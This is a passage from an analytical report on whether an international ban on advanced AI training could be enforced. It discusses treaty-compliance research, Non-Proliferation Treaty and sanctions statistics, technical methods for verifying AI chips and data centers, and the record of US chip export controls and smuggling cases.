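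They illustrate this with two countries that would each charge tariffs of 100% without an agreement. If either cheats on an agreed cut, the other returns to high tariffs for a time. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. The threat of two periods of high tariffs is enough to enforce a 5% cut. Even the threat of a permanent return to high tariffs cannot enforce a cut deeper than about 37%, so the countries cannot sustain free trade by this threat alone.

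The exact figures depend on the assumptions about tariffs, but the logic also applies to an AI ban. Such a ban would be about as deep as a treaty can get, because it would forbid work on which governments and companies are spending enormous sums. A threat to resume the race may not be enough to sustain the ban, just as a threat to restore tariffs cannot sustain free trade in the example. The parties might need to add penalties from outside the agreement, such as cutting off trade.

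Those penalties need not be written into the treaty. The political scientist Dai credits Downs and colleagues with showing that the United States and the Soviet Union kept some arms agreements partly because each expected to be punished for a dramatic violation, although the treaties had no formal enforcement provisions. This also complicates the PNAS finding on enforcement, since violating a treaty with no penalty clause may still bring serious penalties.

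Both sides of the dispute are probably right about different violations. Under the MIRI draft, many governments would lack the competence to find every chip cluster that belonged on the register, and companies would disagree about what counts as one training run. Technical help and clearer definitions would solve most of these problems, but they wouldn't stop a government that had decided to build superintelligence in secret. The Soviet biological weapons program shows that governments sometimes make such decisions. Chayes and Chayes want to judge a treaty by whether overall compliance is acceptable given its purpose. That is reasonable for most treaties, but even one successful violation of an AI ban might be unacceptable.

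They also give an example of a treaty that failed even though its members fully complied. Members of the whaling convention kept within their quotas, but the quotas were too high and the whale population crashed. An AI agreement could fail in the same way if every state respected a compute threshold that was set too high.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The statistical work closest to containment concerns nuclear weapons. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* notes that only North Korea has left the treaty in 50 years, and that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. That record is impressive, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, as one would expect if states that want the bomb stay out.

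*Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, tries to correct for this. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains the method. Fuhrmann and Lupu treated each country in each year as a separate case and estimated how likely it was to ratify the NPT, based on its known characteristics. They then matched members with very similar non-members. In the matched sample, the estimated annual probability of pursuing nuclear weapons was 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members, a reduction of more than 80%.

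Fuhrmann and Lupu counted 13 earlier quantitative studies, of which six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Only a few countries have built the bomb, and the start and end dates of many weapons programs are uncertain, so CSIS warns that reclassifying a few events can change a study's conclusions.

Matching also works only on characteristics that researchers can observe, and they can't observe a government's secret wish for a bomb. Suppose that membership has no effect, and that governments which secretly want the bomb pursue it in 10% of years and the rest in 0.5%. To produce Fuhrmann and Lupu's figures, about 65% of the matched non-members would have to secretly want the bomb, but only about 7% of the members. That is a very large hidden difference, and their own sensitivity tests also suggest that only a large one could reverse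 their conclusion. Such a difference is possible, though, because a government that strongly wants the bomb has an obvious reason to refuse the treaty.

CSIS calls the study the most credible statistical answer so far, but suspects that the treaty's true effect may be impossible to isolate. Membership can also restrain a country that had no interest in the bomb when it joined, because a later government that wants one may find that leaving the treaty and expelling the inspectors would reveal its plans. In *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties*, Herzog (2025) makes the related point that every state gives something up when it renounces nuclear weapons, because nobody can predict a state's security far ahead.

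More recent scholarship is mostly favourable to the treaty. Kaplow (2022), in *Signing Away the Bomb*, describes the nonproliferation regime as a surprising success. Davis Gibbons and Herzog (2022), in *Durable institution under fire?*, attribute the treaty's success to features that worked while one or two superpowers dominated the world, and ask whether those features will still work when power is more widely spread.

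### Sanctions that succeed unseen

Selection may have made the Non-Proliferation Treaty look more effective than it was, but it can make sanctions look less effective. Suppose ten states consider building a bomb, knowing they would face sanctions. Eight depend heavily on foreign trade and drop the idea. The other two are already isolated, so they go ahead and continue after the sanctions begin. Counting only the cases where sanctions were imposed would give two failures and leave out the eight states that the threat deterred.

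Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that the US Congress made the threat of sanctions believable in the late 1970s by passing laws that required them, and that Washington then began to impose them regularly. Miller tested the argument with statistics on countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, a new list of American sanctions episodes, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. He concludes that sanctions have failed to halt nuclear weapons programs already under way but have deterred states from starting them, especially states that depend on the United States for trade or protection.

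According to a 2014 Brown University profile of Nicholas Miller, nearly a dozen states began nuclear weapons programs between 1960 and 1980, or roughly one every two years, and only a couple had done so since. In his thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014), Miller attributes most of this decline to the deterrent effect of sanctions. He finds that the threat of sanctions usually does not stop an existing program, but that it can if the state depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk of sanctions, as Taiwan did.

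Julia MacDonald, who reviewed Miller's later book in a roundtable from the international security forum ISSF, finds his case for sanctions convincing from the mid-1970s on. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 and gained members over the same decades, partly because of pressure from allies. Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimate and Miller's may therefore partly measure the same restraint, so one cannot add the two effects.

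Sanctions also deter cheating only if states that comply get relief from them. Miller (2019) urged the United States to make this relief prompt and meaningful, and to stop withholding it over unrelated disputes. In the cheating inequality, S is the difference between what happens to a state that cheats and one that complies, so a state that expects the same sanctions either way loses nothing by cheating.

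For most countries, these findings make an AI ban look more enforceable than the case studies did. A middle-sized country that imports its chips and trades heavily with the United States or China resembles the states that sanctions seem to have deterred. The United States and China differ from those states because neither relies on the other for protection and both already have AI industries at or near the frontier. A ban would require them to halt existing programs, and Miller finds that sanctions usually fail to achieve this.

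### From averages to one agreement

Containment could depend on the least typical member of a treaty, so the treaty's average effect can be a poor guide to whether containment would hold. Suppose that five actors could build superintelligence, and that an AI treaty worked as well as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does in Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimate. If, purely for illustration, their percentages are treated as each actor's independent chance of starting a forbidden project in a given year, the chance that at least one actor starts within ten years is 97% without the treaty and still 44% with it. The treaty does much better at gaining time, raising the average wait for the first attempt from about three years to about eighteen.

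The stakes could strengthen or weaken an AI treaty's actual effect on what states do, depending on whether governments expect superintelligence to bring dominance or disaster. No data set contains a treaty of this kind, so the net effect can't be estimated from past behaviour.

Because an AI agreement has so few essential parties, it may also be better to study them directly than to rely on averages. A statistician estimating a driver's risk of an accident should rely less on the rate for all drivers if they can inspect the car and watch the driver. Much about an AI agreement can also be examined directly, including how many chips each country has, how much electricity a large training run needs and what a satellite or a visiting inspector could see.

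## Engineering estimates: what inspectors could and could not see

Inspectors for an AI agreement would need to know where the world's AI chips are, whether anyone is running an undeclared site, and what the chips at declared sites are doing. The difficulty depends mostly on how large a violation they have to find.

A state trying to break the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP with 1,000 H100s would reach it in about 29 days. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second. If the state achieves 40% of that in practice, the cluster performs 4 × 10^17 operations a second and reaches 10^24 in 2.5 million seconds. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) gives the rated power of Nvidia's servers as about 1.28 kilowatts per chip, so the cluster needs about 1.3 megawatts. With 100,000 H100s, the same run would take seven hours, but the servers would need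 about 130 megawatts. The MIRI drafters assumed a faster number format, in which both runs would take less than half as long.

A violator can therefore shorten the run by using a larger site. The larger site is much easier to see, but inspectors have to find it before the run starts, because a seven-hour run is too short for them to react. They would have a few weeks to react to a run at the smaller site.

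### Where the chips are

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2024 MIRI report by Scher and Thiergart, recommends tracking chips rather than relying on a search for secret data centers. Inspectors would register each chip at the factory, follow it to a declared site and check that it stays there. The last step needs little technology. Inspectors would visit the site, count the chips and install cameras, and they could start now if governments let them in.

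Chips could also report their own location. A chip would answer signals from servers in known places, and the delay would show how far away it could be. This would save many visits and reveal only the chip's rough position. But the chip would have to prove its identity with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the answer. Scher and Thiergart think chips would probably need better protection against tampering first.

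New chips are the easier part of the problem. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a paper from the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out that only three firms make the high-speed memory that AI chips need, and that TSMC dominates the packaging that joins memory to processor. They consider a secret factory for leading AI chips infeasible today and probably for some years. Governments could close any factory whose output inspectors could not track.

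The chips that already exist are harder to account for, because nobody registered them when they were sold. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 20.2 million have been produced, and that 15.7 million of these can be traced to the companies that own them. They expect that further work could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for.

These figures come from the research group Epoch AI, and they are H100-equivalents, although Koopmanschap and Barten call them chips. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a Google chip 2.3 times as fast as an H100 counts as 2.3, so the number of physical chips that inspectors would have to find could be quite different from these figures. "Traced" also overstates what Epoch AI does. It models ownership from sales figures, company disclosures and analysts' estimates, without following individual chips, and its ownership data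 do not include the chips' locations.

Concentrated ownership would help inspectors. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If they cooperated, inspectors could register most of that computing power fairly quickly.

Counting chips from outside a country is much less precise when the country does not cooperate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world total, or about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, not counting smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which also counts smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, estimates 2.8 million, with a 90% range from 1.8 million to 4.8 million. That range spans three million H100-equivalents, enough for 3,000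 clusters of the size in the example.

The example needs only 0.005% of the world's stock, and no public estimate is nearly that precise. A real regime would produce better estimates because it could demand manufacturers' sales records and visit the buyers, but nobody knows how much better. For now, the count is more useful as an upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster. If inspectors registered all new chips, that limit would stop rising, and they would only need to search for hidden sites that use chips made before the agreement began.

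### Finding undeclared sites

Koopmanschap and Barten rate several ways of finding a data center that nobody has declared. If its owner makes no special effort to hide it, their ratings are as follows, with the size of the site in H100-equivalents:

| Method | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | works | works | fails | fails |
| Images from aircraft | works | works | partly works | fails |
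| Electricity data | works | partly works | partly works | fails |

If the owner does try to hide the site, they rate all three methods as partly working at 100,000 H100-equivalents and failing at the smaller sizes, though they call the effect of concealment very uncertain. They conclude that hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents "cannot be ruled out", but they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

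Satellite analysts look mainly for cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts of heat but fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres. It usually needs large cooling towers or chillers, which few buildings of that size have. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or supermarket's. At 100, the whole site fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

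The evidence for a limit near 10 megawatts is thin. It comes from one open-source program, which detected every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that a single analysis cannot show how small a site satellites could find with more effort. The result also does not show how many factories and warehouses the program would wrongly flag in a search of a whole country.

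The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* is more cautious. It finds that satellite images are good for following construction at a known site but poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, because even very large ones can look like generic industrial buildings. Images of a known site can reveal quite a lot. At xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, analysts used the visible cooling equipment to estimate the site's power at 200 to 500 megawatts, and the published figure was 300. In April 2025, people who already knew the site's location hired an aircraft to photograph it. The photographs showed 35 gas turbines, more than twice as many as the company's permits allowed, and xAI began removing the extra ones after public complaints.

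Satellites can also measure heat. The British company SatVu has photographed the heat from a large Bitcoin-mining center in Texas, as Space.com reported in *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*. According to Payload, SatVu's images have a resolution of 3.5 metres and can show when a data center turns on its cooling or when a substation starts to warm up. Inspectors could use such images to detect that a supposedly idle site is running, but not to determine what it is computing, since a Bitcoin mine gives off heat too.

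### Electricity records

Parshall thinks electricity data would be more useful than the ratings above suggest. A cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that the MIRI draft leaves unregistered, draws about 26 kilowatts with its cooling, as much as 20 American households. It draws that power day and night, while most businesses use far less when closed. In one sample of 796 buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only six used electricity at a nearly constant rate.

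Utilities already find hidden loads of this size. Sacramento's utility gave police lists of customers who averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts, a seventh of what the 16-chip cluster would use. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing electricity at about 4,000 sites in the early 2010s, each drawing an estimated 20 to 40 kilowatts. The utility there compared the power entering each part of the network with the power its customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut annual theft by more than 80%.

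Koopmanschap and Barten rate electricity data as failing at 100 H100-equivalents because many ordinary businesses use as much power, and some run around the clock. Parshall's measurements suggest that such steady use is rare enough to narrow the search considerably, so their rating is probably too pessimistic for a country whose utilities cooperate. But Parshall assumes inspectors can trust the meters, which is reasonable when a government is policing its own companies. A cheating government may control the utility, the meters and the police who would follow up a suspicious reading.

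Some clusters would not stand out in the electricity data, so inspectors would have to visit sites at random to find them. Parshall estimates that the United States has about 235,000 sites where a 16-chip cluster might go unnoticed. If inspectors visit a random fraction f of these sites and a violator uses k of them, the chance of missing every cluster is about (1 − f)^k. A run of 10^26 FLOP within two years would take about 130 clusters, and inspectors would need about 2,650 visits a year for a 95% chance of finding at least one. A run of 10^25 FLOP would take 13 clusters and require 24,000 visits a year. For comparison, the American workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

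Smaller violations are harder to catch because there are fewer places where an inspector could find them. Parshall gives no figure for 10^24 FLOP, but two clusters could perform that much computation within two years, so the same formula gives about 90,000 visits a year. All these figures hold only if an inspector who visits the right site always recognises what is there.

### Suppliers and insiders

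A secret site leaves traces in building permits, sales records and the memories of the people who worked on it. These traces also diminish as sites get smaller, because a small site needs fewer suppliers and staff, though it still needs some. Parshall estimates that a 16-chip cluster needs hands-on work by a technician about once a year, and electricians and internet providers may also notice an unusual installation.

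Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider whistleblower programs simple and ready to use, but of unclear effectiveness, because success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Suppose 50 people know about a secret cluster and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it in any year. The chance that at least one reports it is 64% within a year but only 8% within a month, so a 29-day run would probably be over before anyone talked. The inspectors' chances are much better if the insiders already know about the cluster during the months when the violator is buying the chips and preparing the building.

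### How the threshold changes the search

The limit that an agreement sets on training decides which of these sites inspectors have to find. Other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten list set it higher than the MIRI draft does. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) bans runs above 10^25 FLOP, while *A Narrow Path* (2025) and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) both draw the line at 10^27. If a violator is willing to spend a year on the run, and other assumptions stay as in the 29-day example, it needs a cluster of about this size:

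| Limit on a training run | H100s needed to reach it in a year | Power of the servers |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 80 | 0.1 megawatts |
| 10^25 FLOP | 800 | 1 megawatt |
| 10^26 FLOP | 8,000 | 10 megawatts |
| 10^27 FLOP | 80,000 | 100 megawatts |

By Koopmanschap and Barten's ratings, satellites would probably miss the two smaller sites and find the two larger ones if nobody was hiding them. A limit of 10^27 operations is therefore much easier to police than one of 10^24. But it would permit training runs 300 times as large as DeepSeek-V3's, and inspectors cannot determine whether that is safe. The proposals with the higher limit would also require licences for clusters that perform more than 10^17 or 10^18 operations a second (about 100 or 1,000 H100s). Governments would have as much trouble finding unlicensed clusters of that size as MIRI's inspectors would, but missing any one of them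 would matter less.

Inspectors enforcing a strict limit like MIRI's would have to rely on the register of chips and any electricity data they can trust, because they couldn't count on spotting the site from above.

### What the declared chips are doing

The operator of a declared data center could break the rules between inspections, as Iraq did at Tuwaitha. At a site with 100,000 H100s, a run of 10^24 FLOP would use less than 0.1% of the year's computing, so inspectors need a continuous record.

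One way to get it is from the operator's records. The operator records what each chip did, and the inspectors check a random sample, then add up the hours that remain unexplained. If those hours are too few for a forbidden run, the site passes. To check a record, the inspectors repeat part of the computation to see whether the result matches. A company will not hand its models and code to a rival government, so the inspectors have to repeat the computation on computers that both sides trust not to leak anything. Scher and Thiergart call that "a tall order".

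The operator must also be unable to rewrite its records afterwards. To ensure this, it can give the inspectors a hash of each record, a short code computed from the data that would no longer match if the data changed. The inspectors learn nothing about a record's content until they pick it to check. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that if an operator has falsified 0.1% of its records, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of exposing at least one. The number of checks needed does not grow with the size of the data center, so sampling is the manageable part, provided that the records cover everything the chips did.

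Cankaya and colleagues propose monitoring the network to deal with work that the operator never recorded. Devices on every cable leading out of the data center would hash all the traffic, and the operator would have to explain any sample of it with a declared computation. This would make it hard to get the results of a secret run out over those cables, though it would not stop the run itself. Scher and Thiergart favour a simpler restriction for some sites. Groups of chips would have only low-bandwidth connections to other groups, fast enough to answer users' questions but too slow for efficient joint training. They think engineers could do this with minor changes to existing equipment and without seeing any code.

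Power use can also help distinguish training from answering users, because the two have different rhythms. During training, many chips compute together and then exchange results, about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) used simulated data and found that a meter on the whole building could detect at least 96% of training runs when the operator did not try to hide them, with false alarms in 1% of cases. With the best concealment tested, at least 87% of runs were still detected over a day. Other equipment with a similar rhythm would also trigger the alarm.

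A test on real hardware gave better results, though on a much smaller scale. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, attached a sensor to the power cable of a single AI chip. The system caught all 188 episodes of hidden training in the test, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. However, it learned what permitted work looks like from a reference recording, and if that recording was corrupted, it could miss training without any sign of a problem. One false alarm is too few to establish a reliable rate, but at one per 8.8 hours, a data center with 100,000 monitored chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour.

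Inspectors would need a way to handle such alarms. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper, notes that mismatched records might result from cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. The agreement will soon collapse if inspectors treat every fault as a violation, but excusing every fault would let a cheater always blame a malfunction. Cankaya wants the parties to agree beforehand on a series of increasingly thorough investigations that ends in a verdict. Otherwise, every request for an investigation could become a public accusation, as with the IAEA's special inspections.

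The chips could also do some of the monitoring. Some of Nvidia's chips already have a feature called Confidential Computing, which protects code and data even from whoever operates the machine and can show which program is running. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state. They describe a separate secure processor beside each AI chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. They think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

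When none of this gives enough assurance, inspectors can have the machines switched off, which is why Koopmanschap and Barten regard declared sites as a solvable problem. The more complicated methods are meant to keep the chips in use.

### What exists today

Much of the equipment is already in use for other purposes. Satellites photograph data centers, smart meters record electricity use, and stock exchanges and telephone companies copy their network traffic for regulators or the police. Nuclear inspectors have decades of experience with cameras, seals and visits. An AI agreement could start with these tools, although adapting them would take some work.

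Other parts are at the laboratory stage. Besides Kimpson's sensor, Cankaya mentions early experiments with wiping a computer's memory in a way that an outsider can check, which would show that nothing is hidden there. Researchers at Rice University have used a commercial switch to build a device that removes hidden messages from network traffic. A treaty would probably need a purpose-built version that is harder to sabotage, and nobody has made one.

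None of these systems has been built in full. Cankaya and colleagues have published a design for their network device and expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The data center that rival governments would both trust, the secure processor beside each chip and the worldwide chip register are also proposals.

### How the main reports differ

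In a November 2024 report, Scher and Thiergart think that countries could probably verify many kinds of AI agreement even if they needed to do so very soon. They say the vast majority of the methods they review still need years of research, but they expect physical access to make up for the missing technology. Inspectors who can walk through a data center and watch its cables need fewer sophisticated devices. The difficulty then becomes more political than technical, because governments would have to admit the inspectors.

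Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification: security features in the chips, monitors on the network, sensors for things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They believe that each layer could be enough on its own if states fully developed it. The three that depend on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. The three technical layers can probably be circumvented until there has been substantial progress, and Baker and colleagues don't estimate when that will happen.

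Their report covers only the use of thousands of chips for several months. At the speed assumed in the example, 5,000 H100s would perform about 1.6 × 10^25 operations in three months, 16 times the limit in the MIRI draft. Their qualified optimism therefore does not apply to a much smaller run of 10^24 operations.

A third large report from 2025, the Oxford-led *Verification for International AI Governance*, comes closest to a timetable. Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data center computations today but could after five years of serious effort, though elsewhere they say "a few years". They propose installing special monitoring hardware in data centers and building a shared data center for confidential checks. Their conclusion is more impressive because they make pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can train large models across many sites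 with little loss of efficiency and that better methods may rapidly reduce the computing power needed. But they too are describing what states could achieve with serious effort, and the five years would start only once states began that effort.

The 2026 papers narrow the disagreement somewhat. Cankaya argues for a system that technicians could add to existing data centers within weeks or months, using parts that already have suppliers. This is a design goal, and he published the draft partly to have experts point out its mistakes. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if the limit on training falls, it will still be feasible to track new chips and monitor declared ones, but not to find hidden sites. If they are right, research on better monitoring devices will make an agreement cheaper and more acceptable but will not solve its hardest problem, which is finding those sites.

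### No test against a determined state

Nobody has tried any of these systems against a government determined to defeat them. Utilities caught cannabis growers and cryptocurrency miners, and satellite analysts studied companies that mostly wanted to advertise their data centers. A state could assign thousands of engineers to find a weakness and could rehearse in secret on copies of the monitoring equipment. But the estimates could also be too pessimistic, because intelligence agencies may be able to find things public researchers cannot.

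Combining methods should improve detection, but it is hard to know by how much. If three independent methods each have a 50% chance of catching a violation, at least one will succeed 87.5% of the time. If a government can defeat all three by the same means, such as controlling who enters the site, the chance stays close to 50%. Baker and colleagues call their six layers largely independent. That is plausible if the violator is a company, but less so if it is a state that employs the staff, runs the power grid and guards the site.

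Governments could learn more about this before they sign a treaty. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programs and exercises in which one team tries to defeat a system another team built. A country could have one agency set up an undeclared cluster of 1,000 chips on its own territory, and see how long another agency took to find it with only the access a treaty would give foreign inspectors. A series of these exercises would give the first measured values of p for this kind of violation, although a team hiding from its own government would have less help than a project the government was hiding.

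## Chip export controls: a restriction already being enforced

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep the best AI chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. These controls are far from a containment agreement, because China never agreed to them and American companies may still build whatever they like. But companies, smugglers and a powerful government have had four years to look for ways around them, which makes them a much harder test of enforcement than any laboratory test of a monitoring device.

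### What the rules cover and who enforces them

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues and enforces the rules. The first, dated 7 October 2022, covered advanced chips, equipment for making them and computers built with them, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Exporters need a licence to send these goods to China, and BIS has usually refused one for the best chips.

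The rules also cover goods made abroad. The United States claims authority over any foreign-made chip produced with American technology or software, which includes nearly every advanced chip. An American agency can therefore tell TSMC in Taiwan whom not to supply. The Netherlands and Japan restrict exports of chipmaking equipment under their own laws, and ASML's most advanced machines cannot legally be exported to China. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Chhabra (2025) attributes China's shortage of good chips to its lack of this equipment.

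The bureau is small for its job. In 2025 it had fewer than 600 employees to handle every kind of controlled export, not only chips. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, pointed out that a single export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia. Congress has since raised the bureau's budget by more than a fifth. Sellers still do much of the everyday checking. They have to find out who their customers really are, and they lose a sale if a customer turns out to be barred from buying.

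### Tightening, loosening and bargaining

The rules have changed often:

| Date | Change | China's access |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First licence requirement for leading AI chips and chipmaking equipment | Tighter |
| October 2023 | New limits that take in chips Nvidia had designed to fall just outside the old ones | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-speed memory and more equipment | Tighter |
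| January 2025 | A worldwide licensing system, the AI Diffusion Rule | No change, as the government never enforced it |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip made for China | Tighter |
| August 2025 | H20 sales in return for 15% of the revenue | Looser |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200, a much better chip | Looser |
| November 2026 | Licence requirement for large-scale rental to Chinese companies | Tighter |

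The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), sees a clear long-term trend towards tighter control, though it moved "in fits and starts".

The early gap in the controls mattered because DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese success of the period, used chips that were legal when Nvidia sold them. To stay within the 2022 limits, Nvidia slowed the connections between its chips and sold the result, the H800, to Chinese customers until October 2023. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a tiny share of the world's chip supply.

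Later changes had less to do with technical mistakes. In November 2025 the US put a one-year hold on a rule extending its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms, and China suspended new controls on rare earths. On 2 December Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, urged senators to resist pressure to sell China H200-class chips. Six days later President Trump said he would allow the sales, with the US government taking 25% of the proceeds. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* then replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review.

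A government that sells exceptions gives its rival a reason to wait for a better offer and gains a financial interest in granting more of them. The cheating inequality leaves out both problems. It assumes that the parties want the restriction to hold and covers only whether they can catch and punish a violator, but here the enforcer itself was unsure how much it wanted the restriction.

The November 2026 rule shows that bargaining does not always override chip controls. The bureau issued it on 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that chip controls were still in dispute after the meeting. Oddly, though, the bureau described the rule as written by the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas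 data centres* (Stan, 2026). *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (Hindustan Times, 2026) mentions divisions in the administration over foreign chip sales. The rule also came days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of passing Nvidia chips to China. Without that scandal, the rule probably would not have come out so quickly.

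### Smuggled chips

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a 2025 CNAS report, gives the best-known estimate of smuggling. Nobody counts smuggled chips, so the estimate is based on public reports of smuggling, with an allowance for what those reports miss. It puts the number of AI chips that reached China illegally in 2024 between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. The range is so wide that smuggled chips could be a trivial part of China's supply or a large one.

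Newer estimates of China's total chip stock do not establish how many chips have been smuggled. ChinaTalk's estimate is 1.7 million H100-equivalents higher than Epoch AI's, but the gap combines smuggling, renting and differences in method, and nobody has determined how much each contributes.

Prosecutions give firmer figures for a smaller part of the trade, though these figures are allegations unless a court has ruled on them. In November 2025 the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* announced charges against four people in a case involving just under $4 million in payments from China. A month later prosecutors in Texas said a network had exported or tried to export at least $160 million in Nvidia chips. In autumn 2026 federal agents arrested the owner of a California technology company over more than $300 million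 in servers, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*.

The largest case became public in March 2026. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers from an American manufacturer in 2024 and 2025 while hiding who would get them. At least $510 million of the servers allegedly went to China in a few weeks of spring 2025. In December 2026 prosecutors connected the scheme to Megaspeed, according to Oreskovic (2026), *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*. Prosecutors say some of the customers had ties to the Chinese military.

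At the MIRI drafters' price of about $31,000 per H100, $510 million would buy roughly 16,000 chips. At the speed assumed in the engineering estimates, they could complete a 10^24 FLOP run in under two days. One group of alleged smugglers could therefore have supplied, in less than a month, many times the chips a violator of the MIRI draft would need.

The same price gives a very rough guess at the share of the trade that prosecutors have found. If 140,000 chips a year went to China in both 2024 and 2025, they were worth nearly $9 billion. The goods that prosecutors specifically allege went to China, or were meant to, were worth about $1 billion, or a ninth of that. The true share could be very different, because the CNAS estimate has a wide range. In the largest case, the purchases began in 2024 and the first arrests came in 2026, long after most of the servers had allegedly left. Detection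 that late adds little to p, the chance of catching a cheater in time.

The defendants in that case also allegedly tried to deceive the manufacturer's auditors and Commerce Department inspectors about where the servers were. Treaty inspectors would therefore have to confirm that the machines in a warehouse work and match the register, not just count them.

A single licensing decision can matter more than smuggling. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* finds that if the United States sold China three million H200s in 2026, they would provide more computing power than China could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. At the CNAS median estimate, smuggling would take 21 years to supply that many chips.

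### Rented chips and chip location

For most of the four years, the rules mainly covered the movement of chips, so a Chinese company could rent time on chips in Malaysia that it could not have imported into China. Lawyers still disagree about whether some of these arrangements were legal. ChinaTalk argues that without a rule requiring cloud companies to identify their customers, the US government cannot know how China uses this computing power or how its companies get around the rules.

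The November 2026 rule is the first serious attempt to close this route. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data center in the world that they know will provide more than a certain amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the Commerce Department considers more likely than usual to let chips through to other countries. American companies operating there are exempt if their suppliers file reports. Washington may penalise countries that tolerate evasion, for example with import restrictions.

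The rental limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. At the speed assumed earlier, a cluster that size would take 38 days to perform 10^24 FLOP and about a year to perform 10^25. That limit is sensible for a government trying to keep a rival from training the very largest models, but the same cluster would be nearly fifty times the registration threshold in the MIRI draft.

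The rule also relies heavily on what suppliers know. It demands "robust due diligence" on customers and their owners, as quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Huang told a Senate committee in December 2026 that diversion was hard for Nvidia to control because it probably happened at the level of the "customer's customer's customer". This is a fair description of the difficulty, though a convenient one for a seller, and it is the main argument for chips that report their location.

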